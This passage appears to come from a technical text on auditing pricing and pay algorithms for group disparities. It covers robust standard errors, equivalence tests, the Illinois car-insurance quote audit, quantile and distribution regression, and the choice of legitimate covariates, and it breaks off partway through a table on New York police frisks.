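Since no real system has a coefficient of exactly zero, an audit usually allows some disparity, such as 5% of the average price. The tolerance applies to the coefficient, not to the gap each customer faces. With a tolerance of $20, the insurer whose coefficient is $19 would pass, although all its customers are in strata with a $40 gap. A stratum with 5% of the regression's weight could have a $300 gap and add only $15 to the coefficient. The insurer that prices by the square of the risk score would fail by $40, even though it charges everyone with the same score the same price.

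## Running the regression test on an algorithm's output

An auditor who has already seen the results can pick the covariates, formula or tolerance that gives the verdict they want. Huang and Hooker set out a procedure that prevents this by fixing every choice in advance. They also replace the usual standard errors, which are wrong for most pricing algorithms, and try the procedure on car insurance quotes from Illinois.

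### Choices the auditor makes in advance

The auditor first chooses a criterion, here the mean-based relaxation, and then specifies A, L and Y. If the data doesn't include people's groups, the auditor documents how they inferred them and how accurate the inference is likely to be. The auditor then sets the tolerance, the significance level and the formula for the standard error, and finally chooses the sample, which should have the same mix of risks as the insurer's customers.

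The auditor then requests all the quotes within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model partway through. For each quote, the auditor records the price, the group, the covariates, the time and the version of the model. After recording all the quotes, the auditor runs the regression and compares the result with the tolerance.

The verdict can be pass, fail or insufficient information. If the algorithm fails, the auditor looks for the variables responsible and repeats the test within risk tiers and regions. The insurer might then remove or recalibrate a variable, retrain the model with a fairness constraint, or accept regular monitoring.

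Choosing in advance does not guarantee choosing well, since an auditor can commit to the wrong formula for L.

### Residuals that are not noise

A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary from one sample to the next. The classical formula treats each outcome as the regression's prediction plus random noise, with the same amount of noise for everyone. But most pricing algorithms have no noise, because the same profile always gets the same price. If the regression predicts $400 for a driver and the insurer quotes $450, a repeat request will also return $450. The $50 residual is approximation error, the difference between the insurer's formula and the regression's approximation of it.

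The coefficients can still vary, because each sample contains different profiles. The earlier insurer prices by the square of the risk score, charging $0, $100 or $400. An auditor who sampled only scores of 0 and 1 would fit a line that rises by $100 per point. With scores of 1 and 2, the line would rise by $300 per point. If prices followed a straight line, every sample would give the same slope.

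Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) describe this effect in detail in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. They credit Halbert White with showing in 1980 that a different formula, the sandwich estimator, gives correct standard errors in large samples even when the regression has the wrong shape. Huang and Hooker apply this result to fairness audits.

The classical formula goes wrong when the residuals are larger in one group than in the other. Suppose that 1,000 zip codes all have the same accident costs, and that 100 of them have mostly minority residents. The coefficient is then just the difference between two average prices. If prices have a standard deviation of $60 in the minority zip codes and $30 in the others, the correct standard error is

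√(60²/100 + 30²/900) = √37, or about $6.10.

The classical formula pools the residuals, which has the effect of dividing each group's variance by the other group's size:

√(60²/900 + 30²/100) = √13, or about $3.60.

The classical standard error is therefore about 40% too small. If the two standard deviations were swapped, it would be too large, at $6.10 instead of the correct $3.60. The auditor has to calculate both standard errors to find out whether the classical one is too small or too large.

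### The sandwich formula and HC3

Let xᵢ be the list of regression variables for profile i, including a 1 for the intercept. Let X be the table with one such list in each row, and let rᵢ be the residual. The classical formula estimates the variances of the coefficients as s²(X′X)⁻¹, where s² is the average squared residual. The sandwich formula is

(X′X)⁻¹ (Σ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢ′) (X′X)⁻¹.

Its name comes from the middle term, which sits between two identical ones. The standard errors are the square roots of the entries on the diagonal.

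The formula is simpler for the coefficient on A alone. Let Ãᵢ be what remains of a person's A after a regression on L, as in the derivation of the regression's weights. Then

classical: SE² = s² / Σ Ãᵢ²

sandwich: SE² = Σ Ãᵢ² rᵢ² / (Σ Ãᵢ²)².

The sandwich formula gives more weight to the residuals that affect the coefficient most. In the example with 1,000 zip codes, Ã is 0.9 for a minority zip code and −0.1 for any other, so a minority zip code's squared residual counts 81 times as much. The two formulas agree when the size of the residuals is unrelated to the size of Ã.

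Huang and Hooker recommend HC3, a version of robust standard errors that corrects a problem in small samples. A profile with unusual characteristics pulls the fitted line toward itself, which makes its residual too small. HC3 divides each residual by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the profile's leverage, a measure of this pull between 0 and 1. In a simple comparison of two groups, the leverage is 1 divided by the size of the profile's group. HC3 therefore increases the residuals of minority zip codes by about 1% if there are 100 of them and by 25% if there are five. Generalized linear models need a similar correction.

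The two formulas often give very different standard errors. Buja and colleagues used data on 505 Los Angeles census tracts to relate homelessness to six neighborhood characteristics. The sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the classical ones. They argue that classical standard errors are more often too small than too large, because approximation errors tend to be largest for extreme cases. In the Illinois audit, the ratio of HC3 to classical standard errors ranged from 0.685 to 1.775. The classical error was too small for 20 insurers and too large for 14.

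The sandwich formula measures uncertainty about the coefficient that the same regression would give for the whole population. It does not correct that coefficient if it is a poor measure of disparity. For the insurer that prices by the square of the risk score, the residuals happen to have the same spread in both groups, so the two formulas agree. With 5,000 customers from each group, the standard error is $0.80 and the 90% confidence interval around the false $60 gap runs from about $58.70 to $61.30.

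### What the interval refers to

A 90% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true coefficient in 90% of repeated samples. Huang and Hooker assume that the profiles are independent random draws from a population. If an auditor draws 2,000 profiles at random from an insurer's million customers, the true coefficient is the one for all million customers, and a repeated sample is another random draw of 2,000 of them.

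The meaning of a standard error is less clear when the data cover the whole population. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, give the example of data on all 50 US states. These data give the exact difference in an average between two types of state at one point in time, so the standard error should be zero. When a random sample contains a share f of each group, the usual standard error of a difference in averages should be multiplied by √(1 − f). An auditor with a random 95% of a state's zip codes would therefore multiply the usual standard error by 0.22.

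Anyone who reports the usual interval for complete data is treating the real zip codes as a sample from an imaginary larger population. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) quotes a 1908 paper in which the statistician known as Student noted that such a population "need not actually exist". A regulator might find the imaginary population useful, for example to judge how a pricing formula would treat a somewhat different set of places. But Abadie and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what they want to know before choosing a standard error. They also describe uncertainty that remains with complete data when the question is causal, such as what a state's wages would have been under a different law. This uncertainty does not arise in an audit that only compares actual prices.

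The Illinois audit covers 923 zip codes. ProPublica collected quotes for 1,413 Illinois zip codes but kept only those with average losses between $50 and $300, according to *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, so the 923 are not a random sample of the state. The regression coefficients are exact for those zip codes, and the intervals describe only an imaginary population. Even for that population, the intervals may be too narrow, because HC3 treats each zip code as independent, while insurers often give neighboring zip codes similar prices. The intervals also don't apply to other drivers, since every quote was for the same driver.

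### Significance tests and equivalence tests

A significance test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap as large as the tolerance. The answers can differ, as these examples with a 5% tolerance show:

| Estimated gap | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval | Equivalence verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | Yes | 1.2% to 2.8% | Pass |
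| 2% | 3% | No | −2.9% to 6.9% | Insufficient information |
| 6% | 1% | Yes | 4.4% to 7.6% | Insufficient information |
| 8% | 1% | Yes | 6.4% to 9.6% | Fail |

A system passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If only part of the interval is within the tolerance, the auditor needs more data. A rule based only on significance would flag the system in the first row, even though its gap is almost certainly below 3%, and clear the system in the second row, even though its gap could be nearly 7%.

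The method is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test checks whether the data rule out a gap of 5% or more against one group, and the other does the same for the other group. Each has a 5% error rate. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval fits inside the tolerance, which is why the interval is 90% rather than the usual 95%. A system whose true gap is at or beyond the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing. Donald Schuirmann introduced the method in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two versions of a drug act almost identically.

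Under a significance test, a company benefits from providing less data, because a small sample rarely reveals a significant gap. An equivalence test removes this incentive by making the company show that its gap is small. Huang and Hooker consider this fair because the company controls the system. But a small insurer could treat everyone equally and still be unable to prove it. Even with an estimated gap of zero, it would need a standard error of about 3% or less to pass.

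### How many quotes an audit needs

The required sample size depends on how far the true gap is from the tolerance. Suppose a pilot study with n₀ quotes gives a standard error of s₀. If the auditor expects a true gap of Δ and the tolerance is d, the full audit needs

n ≥ n₀ s₀² (z₁ + z₂)² / (Δ − d)².

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of reaching the correct verdict.

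Suppose a pilot with 200 quotes has a standard error of 3%. If the true gap is 2% and the tolerance is 5%, the audit needs about 1,240 quotes. If the true gap is 4%, it needs about 11,100, because the gap is a third as far from the tolerance.

The formula gives too few quotes when the true gap is near zero, because it accounts for only one limit and chance could push the interval across either. For a true gap of exactly zero, it gives 445 quotes, but with that many the insurer would pass only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would take about 620 quotes.

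### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried the procedure on the same ProPublica quotes that Ritov and colleagues had examined with a kernel test. The driver is again the 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Each of 34 insurers quoted liability coverage in each of the 923 zip codes, for a total of 31,382 quotes.

The 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents are not white count as minority zip codes. The average premium was $482 in these zip codes and $356 in the others, a difference of 35.5%. State risk, which is the average payout per insured car across all insurers, was only 11.6% higher in the minority zip codes.

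Huang and Hooker ran a separate regression for each insurer:

log(premium) = μ + βA + γ log(state risk) + ψ(Chicago) + residual.

A is 1 for a minority zip code, and Chicago is 1 for a zip code in the city. To pass, an insurer needed the 90% interval for the ratio of prices in minority and other zip codes to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, and the gap to be within $18.51, which is 5% of the average premium of $370.

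All 34 insurers failed the test. The estimated gap ranged from $34 a year (a ratio of 1.09) at Garrison, part of the USAA group, to $158 (a ratio of 1.43) at Metropolitan Property and Casualty. The insurers belong to 15 corporate groups, so they are not 34 independent cases. The two State Farm companies, for example, have the same estimated gap and standard error.

The new standard errors did not change these verdicts. With the classical standard errors, every insurer's interval still falls on the same side of both limits or crosses the same one. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that the disparities are large enough to detect with either formula. Their correction matters much more in a separate test for proxy variables.

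### How much depends on the 5% margin

The choice of tolerance matters more. If the ratio band had been the only condition, the results would have been:

| Position of the interval | Insurers | Verdict on the ratio alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely within the 0.80–1.25 band | 17 | Pass |
| Across the upper limit | 8 | Insufficient information |
| Entirely above the upper limit | 9 | Fail |

Half of the failures therefore depend entirely on the 5% margin. Huang and Hooker write that none of the intervals approaches the upper limit of the band, but their full results show eight intervals crossing that limit and nine beyond it. The intervals they label as 90% are also really 80% intervals, because they extend only about 1.28 standard errors on each side. Widening them to 90% changes none of the counts above, and all 34 insurers still fail the joint rule.

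The ratio condition adds nothing to the joint rule. Huang and Hooker calculate every insurer's dollar gap by applying its estimated percentage gap to the same $370 average, so a limit of $18.51 is a limit of 5%, and any insurer within 5% is also within the ratio band. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a 5% or a 25% difference is acceptable. Under the ratio band, policyholders in minority zip codes could pay up to $92 more for a $370 policy.

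The size of the gap also depends on the regression. ProPublica fitted flexible curves separately to minority and other zip codes, without a Chicago variable, and compared them only where average losses exceeded $200. For Farmers Automobile, this gave a ratio of 2.10, while Huang and Hooker's audit gave 1.34. For Garrison, both methods gave 1.09.

A single coefficient also hides a difference between Chicago and the rest of the state. ProPublica explains that a 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury coverage throughout the city. In Chicago's riskier zip codes, ProPublica found that State Farm Mutual charged almost the same in minority areas as elsewhere, with a ratio of 0.995. Huang and Hooker estimate that the same company charged 25% more in minority zip codes across the whole state. They include a Chicago variable, which allows prices in the city to be higher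 or lower overall, but they assume that the minority gap is the same inside and outside the city. An interaction between the Chicago and minority variables would have given separate estimates. Their procedure calls for a breakdown by region after a failed test, but they do not report one.

Including the Chicago variable may also remove part of a disparity from the regression's estimate. ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums* reports that many insurers charge more throughout the city than in suburbs with similar risk. The regression attributes that difference to Chicago, even if mostly minority residents pay it.

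### The dispute over the risk data

The insurance industry rejected ProPublica's findings as soon as they appeared in 2017. The Property Casualty Insurers Association of America's *Insurance Premiums are Based on Risk of Loss* states that insurers never collect or use race in setting prices. That does not rebut the findings, because a formula that ignores race can still produce a disparity.

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, raised a stronger objection. In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, Lynch (2017) argues that ProPublica compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers in the zip code. Suppose that people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and those who drive 5,000 cost $100. Everyone in one zip code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in another, mostly minority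 zip code drives 5,000. An insurer that charges a high-mileage driver $200 in both places is pricing risk correctly. But average losses are $200 in the first zip code and $100 in the second, so the driver appears to pay twice as much relative to risk in the minority area.

ProPublica and its partner, Consumer Reports, replied that they had found consistent results for more than 40 driver profiles. Their full reply is in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017). But testing more profiles does not solve the problem Lynch raised, because in his example a low-mileage driver would pay $100 in both zip codes and would also appear to pay twice as much relative to risk in the minority area.

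Lynch's example shows that the method can produce a false disparity, but not that it did so in Illinois. His explanation would apply there only if drivers in minority zip codes were safer or drove less than drivers in white zip codes with the same average losses, with riskier roads making up the difference. If drivers in minority zip codes were instead worse risks, the comparison would understate the disparity. Neither side published the data needed to check this.

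Lynch also objected that an insurer's own losses may differ from the average for all insurers, the only one of his objections that Huang and Hooker mention. ProPublica had evidence on this from one insurer, Nationwide, which disclosed its own losses in a 2015 California filing. Using those figures increased the disparity at a Nationwide subsidiary from 14% to 21%. Random errors in the Illinois risk figures could not explain most of the gap either. To do so, the figures would have to understate risk in minority areas in particular, because even if premiums rose in full proportion to state risk, an 11.6% difference in risk would still leave minority zip codes paying about 21% more.

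Lynch also notes that they might do so because of differences in coverage. The quotes were all for the same policy, but the Illinois losses came from policies with different payout limits. If drivers in minority zip codes tend to buy policies with lower limits, insurers pay out less there for the same accidents, so those areas look safer than they are.

State regulators also criticized the analysis. Insurance Journal's *ProPublica Report Alleges Auto Insurers Overcharge Minorities* (2017) reports that the Illinois insurance department called the method incomplete and oversimplified. Lynch (2021), in *Rating Automobile Insurance*, quotes figures from California's regulator for two insurers that charged 25% more in "underserved" areas, where one insurer's losses were 40% higher and the other's were 27% higher.

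Lynch's slides also contain trade association figures for Illinois. In Chicago, the figure is 55.0% for minority neighborhoods and 53.8% for others. In the rest of the state, it is 57.2% and 58.5%. These percentages are unlabeled but appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. If so, they are evidence against large overcharges on average. If minority neighborhoods outside Chicago paid 25% too much relative to everyone else, their loss ratio would be about 47%. But loss ratios average over all customers, so a safe driver with excellent credit could still pay more in a minority neighborhood than in a white one with the same risk.

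Huang and Hooker present Illinois as an illustration of their method, not as proof of intentional discrimination. They point out that the minority variable describes neighborhoods instead of customers, and that the quotes are not premiums anyone paid. The loss data are from 2012 to 2014, while the premiums are from 2017. The test uses only two covariates, so approved rating factors missing from the data might explain part of the gap. Insurers hold much of the missing information, and ProPublica and Consumer Reports asked them to release their own losses by zip code.

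## Measuring differences beyond the mean

The Illinois audit reported one average gap for each insurer, but an average can hide how much a gap varies across the distribution. Kim (2026), in *Does the Gender Wage Gap Originate at Labor Market Entry?*, compared the hourly wages of recent college graduates in South Korea. In the 2016–2019 surveys, women earned about 2.5% less on average than men with similar ages, education and jobs. But the gap was close to zero at the 10th percentile, the wage that 10% of comparable workers fall below, and more than 5% at the 90th.

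A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the men and women in one stratum, such as accountants with five years' experience, earn these wages:

| Hourly wage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 20% |
| $30 | 50% | 75% |
| $50 | 30% | 5% |

Men average $34 and women $29. Between the 70th and 95th percentiles, women earn $20 less than men at the same percentile, and at every other percentile the two groups earn the same. The mean gap is the average of the gaps at all percentiles, here 25% of $20, or $5. To find where the $5 comes from, an auditor can compare the groups at chosen percentiles or pay cutoffs, or measure the distance between their whole distributions.

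### Quantile regression

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, estimates the gap at a chosen percentile:

Q_τ(Y | A, L) = μ_τ + β_τ A + γ_τ L.

For the 90th percentile, τ is 0.9, and Q_τ is the outcome that 90% of people with the same A and L do not exceed. If A is 1 for women, β_τ is how much more women get than men at that percentile. Quantile regression with τ = 0.9 minimizes the sum of weighted absolute errors instead of squared errors. Each dollar by which an outcome exceeds the prediction has a weight of 0.9, and each dollar by which it falls short has a weight of 0.1. The sum is lowest when about 10% of the outcomes lie above the prediction. In the example, β_τ is zero at the 10th and 50th percentiles and −$20 at the 90th.

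These are percentiles among people with the same legitimate covariates, so a receptionist at the 90th percentile for receptionists may still earn less than most of the company's employees.

The method doesn't assume that outcomes follow any particular distribution, but it needs the right formula for how they depend on L. For the earlier insurer, which prices by the square of a risk score, a median regression that is linear in the score would show a false gap of $100, compared with $60 from ordinary regression. The usual version also has only one group coefficient per percentile, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel across strata unless the auditor adds interactions between group and L.

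Gaps at percentiles near the ends of the distribution take more data to estimate. If outcomes follow a bell curve, estimating the gap at the 90th percentile as precisely as the mean gap takes about three times as many people, and at the 99th percentile about 14 times as many.

Round numbers cause a different problem. If the share of women earning $50 in the example rose from 5% to 11%, the gap at the 90th percentile would drop from $20 to zero, although men would still be almost three times as likely to earn $50. Kim encountered this problem in the Korean data, where 81% of monthly salaries were multiples of 100,000 won. About 7% of the employed graduates earned exactly 11,507 won an hour, which is 2 million won a month for a 40-hour week.

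### Distribution regression

Distribution regression fixes an outcome and compares how many people in each group exceed it. The auditor fits a separate model at each cutoff c:

P(Y > c | A, L) = Λ(μ_c + β_c A + γ_c L), where Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function Λ turns any number into a probability. *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly, 2009) develops ways to calculate the uncertainty of such estimates and recommends the method as an alternative to quantile regression.

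At a cutoff of $25, 80% of both sexes earn more, so the coefficient is zero. At $40, 30% of men and 5% of women earn more, and the coefficient is about −2.1. The coefficient is a difference in log-odds, which few readers can interpret, and the same value can correspond to very different gaps. In a stratum where 90% of men exceeded the cutoff, it would imply a gap of 37.5 percentage points instead of 25. Kim therefore used the model to predict each woman's chance of exceeding the cutoff twice, once as a woman and once as a man with the same characteristics, and averaged the difference over all the women.

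The auditor must again choose a formula for L, this time at every cutoff. Because the models are separate, their predictions can conflict. For example, they may predict that more people earn over $50 than over $45. Kim fixed this by sorting the predicted shares into the right order.

Comparing rare outcomes requires large samples. With 1,000 people in each group, the auditor could not reliably distinguish a group in which 2% pay a very high price from one in which 1% do. The method also misses differences that fall between the chosen cutoffs and does not show how far above a cutoff people are. Averaging over all the women can hide strata where the gap is reversed.

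### Distances added up over strata

To stop gaps from canceling, the auditor can measure the distance between the groups' distributions in each stratum and then combine the distances. Ghassemi and colleagues use

D = (Σ q(l) W(l)^k)^(1/k).

W(l) is the distance in stratum l, for instance the Wasserstein distance, and the weights q(l) add up to 1. A larger exponent k makes the strata with the largest distances count more. Suppose the distance is $100 in one of 100 equally weighted strata and zero in the rest. The overall distance D is then $1 with k = 1 and $10 with k = 2, and it approaches $100 as k grows.

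The accountants' distance is $5. Suppose that in a second stratum of the same size, every man earns $30 and every woman $35. The mean gaps of −$5 and $5 cancel, but the distance is $5 in both strata, so D is also $5. A reader cannot tell from D that women earn less in one stratum and more in the other, or that the accountants' gap comes from only a quarter of the women.

With exact strata, this method needs no formula for L, but it needs several people from each group in every stratum because chance differences always add to a distance. An insurer might charge $400 or $600 with equal probability, whatever the customer's sex. With ten men and ten women in each stratum, the average distance would be about $35, and adding more strata of that size would not reduce it. With 1,000 of each, it would be less than $4. Shuffling the group labels within each stratum shows how large a distance to expect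 by chance.

### Pay gaps at the bottom and the top

Labor economists have compared pay at different percentiles for decades. Albrecht, Björklund and Vroman (2003), in *Is There a Glass Ceiling in Sweden?*, found that the 1998 gap between men's and women's wages widened from the bottom of the wage distribution to the top, and widened faster near the top. They called this pattern a glass ceiling, and much of it remained after they allowed for age, education, sector, industry and occupation. A gap that is widest among the lowest paid is known as a sticky floor.

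The Korean graduates show a glass ceiling on a smaller scale. Kim controlled for age, grades, marital status, field of study, type of university, industry, region and employer size, among other things. The gaps below are in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small:

| Surveys of 2016–2019 | Women earn less by | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10th percentile | 0.1 | 0.5 |
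| 90th percentile | 5.4 | 1.0 |

The percentile figures include a correction for graduates without full-time jobs, whose potential wages nobody can observe. The uncorrected figures show the same pattern, and an employer's auditor would usually want those, since parity concerns the pay people actually receive.

The average is also misleading about change over time. Between 2008–2011 and 2016–2019 the average gap fell from 3.4 to 2.5 log points, but the gap shrank at the lower percentiles and grew at the upper ones.

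In a distribution regression for 2016–2019, the share of women earning at most 7,000 won an hour was 2.1 percentage points lower than the share predicted for men with the same characteristics. The share earning at most 14,000 won was 5.1 points higher. So women were less likely than comparable men to have very low wages but more likely to have wages in the middle. The share of women earning more than 20,000 won was 1.4 points lower than predicted for comparable men, compared with 0.4 points lower in 2008–2011.

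Other workers show the reverse pattern. *Quantile Selection in the Gender Pay Gap* (2025) compares workers with the same level of education and corrects for people without jobs. Among workers with vocational training, the pay gap was 24.2% at the 25th percentile and 19.7% at the median.

In India, the pattern depends on the kind of job. *An asymmetric gap* (Gotety, Chakraborty and Dutta, 2026) reports figures from Trivedi and Mishra's study of 2020–21. Salaried men earned 103% more than salaried women at the 10th percentile but only 17% more at the 90th. Among casual workers, who are hired by the day or for short spells, men earned 42% more at the 10th percentile and 64% more at the 90th. The figures for casual workers are not adjusted for differences in skills or type of work.

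Gotety and colleagues' comparison of casual workers is also unconditional. Official averages for India show women's daily earnings rising from 63% to 69% of men's between 2022 and 2025. In the four states they studied, however, the distributions stayed far apart. Each year, the share of women earning at or below a certain wage was 54 to 64 percentage points higher than the share of men. This is evidence that the gap in average earnings can narrow while the distributions remain very different, but it cannot show whether the strict criterion holds among similar workers.

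### Loans and insurance

The evidence on credit pricing is more limited. According to Butler, in *Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, Charles, Hurst and Stephens (2008) estimated in *Rates for Vehicle Loans* that the 75th percentile of car loan interest rates was 1.34 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers. But their survey included only 320 Black borrowers. It also lacked credit scores, so differences in credit history could account for some of the gap.

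In *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, Butler, Mayer and Weston (2022) used credit bureau records and found that minority borrowers paid 0.7 points more. This overall figure does not show whether most minority borrowers paid slightly more or a few paid much more. The two results come from different data and controls, so the difference between them is not evidence that the gap grows toward the top.

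Huang and Hooker's audit of car insurance in Illinois estimates only average gaps. Ritov and colleagues' kernel test can detect other differences between distributions, but it does not show at which prices they occur. Quantile regression could show this, though not very precisely, because the Illinois data contain only 104 minority zip codes. Only about ten of them would lie above the 90th percentile of an insurer's prices in those areas.

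### Parity above a threshold

Sometimes only one end of the distribution matters. A hospital may give intensive monitoring to patients whose predicted risk exceeds some level, and differences among low-risk patients may have no consequences. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the groups' distributions to match only from a threshold α upward. They measure violations by the largest remaining gap:

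U(α) = max over c ≥ α of |P(Y ≤ c | group a) − P(Y ≤ c | group b)|.

For the accountants, U is 25 percentage points with a threshold of $40 and zero with a threshold of $60, which nobody reaches.

The method adjusts a finished model's predictions. Suppose an insurer wants parity above $500, with 30% of each group paying more than that. The method ranks each group's customers by their original price. Those in the top 30% pay the average of the two groups' prices at their percentile, or just over $500 if that average is lower. Everyone else pays their original price, capped at $500. The developer can also let the method choose the percentage that reduces accuracy the least.

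Le Nhat and colleagues prove that the expected value of U is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of people from the smallest group in the data used for the adjustment. Quadrupling that number halves the limit, however inaccurate the original model was. On data about law students, crime and California house prices, the method was more accurate than full parity when the threshold was high enough to leave most predictions unchanged. In their simulations, the method also left many predictions for one group clustered just above the threshold.

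This criterion is unconditional, so it counts a high earner and a low earner equally and does not account for legitimate covariates. A developer could apply it separately within each stratum, but the guarantee would then depend on the size of the smallest group in each one. Like the percentile adjustment for full parity, the method requires each person's group at prediction time. *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method that equalizes predictions over a chosen range of percentiles instead of above a fixed value.

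### A Wasserstein test that compares means

*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2025) calculates how far the data would have to move for a model to count as fair. The definition of fairness is a separate choice. The experiments use equal average predictions, with no legitimate covariates, so they check only for differences in means, although the test's name can suggest a broader comparison.

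For a linear model, their formula simplifies to

T = p(1 − p)Δ² / ‖ρ‖²,

where p is one group's share of the people, Δ is the difference in average predictions and ‖ρ‖ is the overall size of the model's coefficients. T is zero whenever the averages are equal. The earlier insurer that charges men $500 and women $400 or $600 would therefore pass if its prices came from such a model.

Li and colleagues tested models that predict the final grades of Portuguese students. On a 20-point scale, a linear model's predicted grades in Portuguese were 0.38 points higher for girls than for boys (p = 0.02), while its predicted grades in math were 0.09 points higher for boys (p = 0.71). Li and colleagues acknowledge that tests of averages can miss differences between distributions, but consider them easier to interpret. An auditor would have to run the test within strata to check conditional parity, and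 it would still compare only means.

### When the average is enough

If one group pays more than another by the same amount at every percentile in every stratum, the mean gap describes the disparity completely. The mean gap is also the right measure of total cost, which can't be calculated from a single percentile gap alone. An average overcharge of $16 for 10,000 customers adds up to $160,000, however unevenly it is distributed.

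The average is a poor measure of harm that comes from a few very high prices. Suppose that non-minority customers and 90% of minority customers pay $400, while the other 10% of minority customers pay $560, or 40% more. The average gap is only $16, or 4%, which is within a 5% tolerance. If some of the customers facing the $560 price drive without insurance instead, an audit of policies sold will omit them, and the average gap will look even smaller.

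When a later decision depends on a cutoff, the relevant comparison is the share of each group above it. Distribution regression makes this comparison, and it is also needed when prices are capped. Suppose a rule limits prices to $600, and 30% of one group and 10% of the other pay the maximum. The 95th percentile is $600 in both groups, even though the shares paying above a cutoff just below $600 differ by 20 percentage points.

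An auditor who runs significance tests at several percentiles or cutoffs has to adjust for the number of tests, since three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. An equivalence test that requires every gap to be within its tolerance needs no adjustment, because a system with even one gap at or beyond its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the company has to show that every gap is small, which takes more data than showing it for the average alone.

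## Choosing the covariates and identifying the groups

Every test described so far needs a list of legitimate covariates and a record of each person's group. People disagree about which covariates are legitimate, and group records often do not exist.

### How one covariate can decide the verdict

Suppose an insurer charges everyone $400, plus $100 if they have a high "shopping score", which a data broker calculates from their purchases. In group a, 60% of customers have a high score, compared with 30% in group b. If the score is not in L, the average price is $460 in group a and $430 in group b, a gap of $30. If the score is in L, everyone in a stratum pays the same price and the gap is zero. With a tolerance of $20, the insurer fails an audit that leaves the score out of L and passes one that includes it. Both audits describe the prices correctly, so more data would not show which result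 is right.

The same thing can happen with any other input. A fixed formula that does not use A always meets the strict criterion when L contains all its inputs, so a company with such a formula can always pass if it chooses its own covariates. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage of their definition that either decision-makers or inspectors can pick the "fair variables", but it is much safer for the inspectors to pick them.

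The $30 gap is the surcharge multiplied by the difference between the groups' shares of high scores, or $100 × (0.6 − 0.3). In a linear regression, leaving out a variable always changes the group coefficient in this way:

coefficient without the variable = coefficient with it + (effect of the variable on the outcome) × (difference in the variable between the groups).

The difference in the last term is between people with the same values of the other covariates. Statisticians call the whole term omitted-variable bias, but it is a bias only if the variable belongs in L. If the shopping score is not a legitimate reason to charge more, the $30 is the disparity itself, and adding the score to the regression hides it. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this error included-variable bias.

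### Omitted- and included-variable bias

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) argue that most regression tests of discrimination suffer from one or both of these biases. Omission is hard to avoid because decision-makers usually know things that are not in the data. If loan officers look at payment histories that the auditor never sees, and those histories differ by race, the audit may find discrimination where there is none.

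Ayres illustrated the opposite error with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company had required a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically reduced the number of eligible Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance, so the requirement was illegal whatever the company's motive. A regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap. But this would have been no defense, because the employees were challenging the diploma requirement itself. Redlining, the practice of denying mortgages and federal loan insurance to people in minority neighborhoods, is a starker example. Jung and colleagues note that an analysis controlling for neighborhood would find no discrimination.

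Some covariates are only partly legitimate. Ayres suggested including them but capping their coefficients at a level the auditor can justify. Suppose customers with a high shopping score cost the insurer $20 a year more in claims. Capping the score's coefficient at $20 accepts that part of the surcharge and leaves $80 unexplained, so the gap is $80 × 0.3, or $24. Jung and colleagues object that such caps are hard to determine and defend in practice.

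Their alternative, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps. The auditor first estimates each person's risk from all the available data, including the protected attribute. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that left out sex would overstate women's risk. The auditor then regresses the decision on group and estimated risk alone. Finally, the auditor calculates how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

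Jung and colleagues present the method as a formal version of Ayres's cap, but the two can give different answers. If the shopping score is the only predictor of claims, people with the same risk have the same score and pay the same price. The risk-adjusted gap is zero, even though the surcharge is five times the extra cost, because the method compares people of equal risk and does not check whether prices rise in proportion to risk. If the score predicts nothing, everyone has the same risk, and the method finds the full $30 gap.

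### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon, so risk here is the probability of finding one. The police frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

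The table compares the odds of a frisk, which are the number of people frisked for each person not frisked, with the odds for white pedestrians:

| Covariates | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

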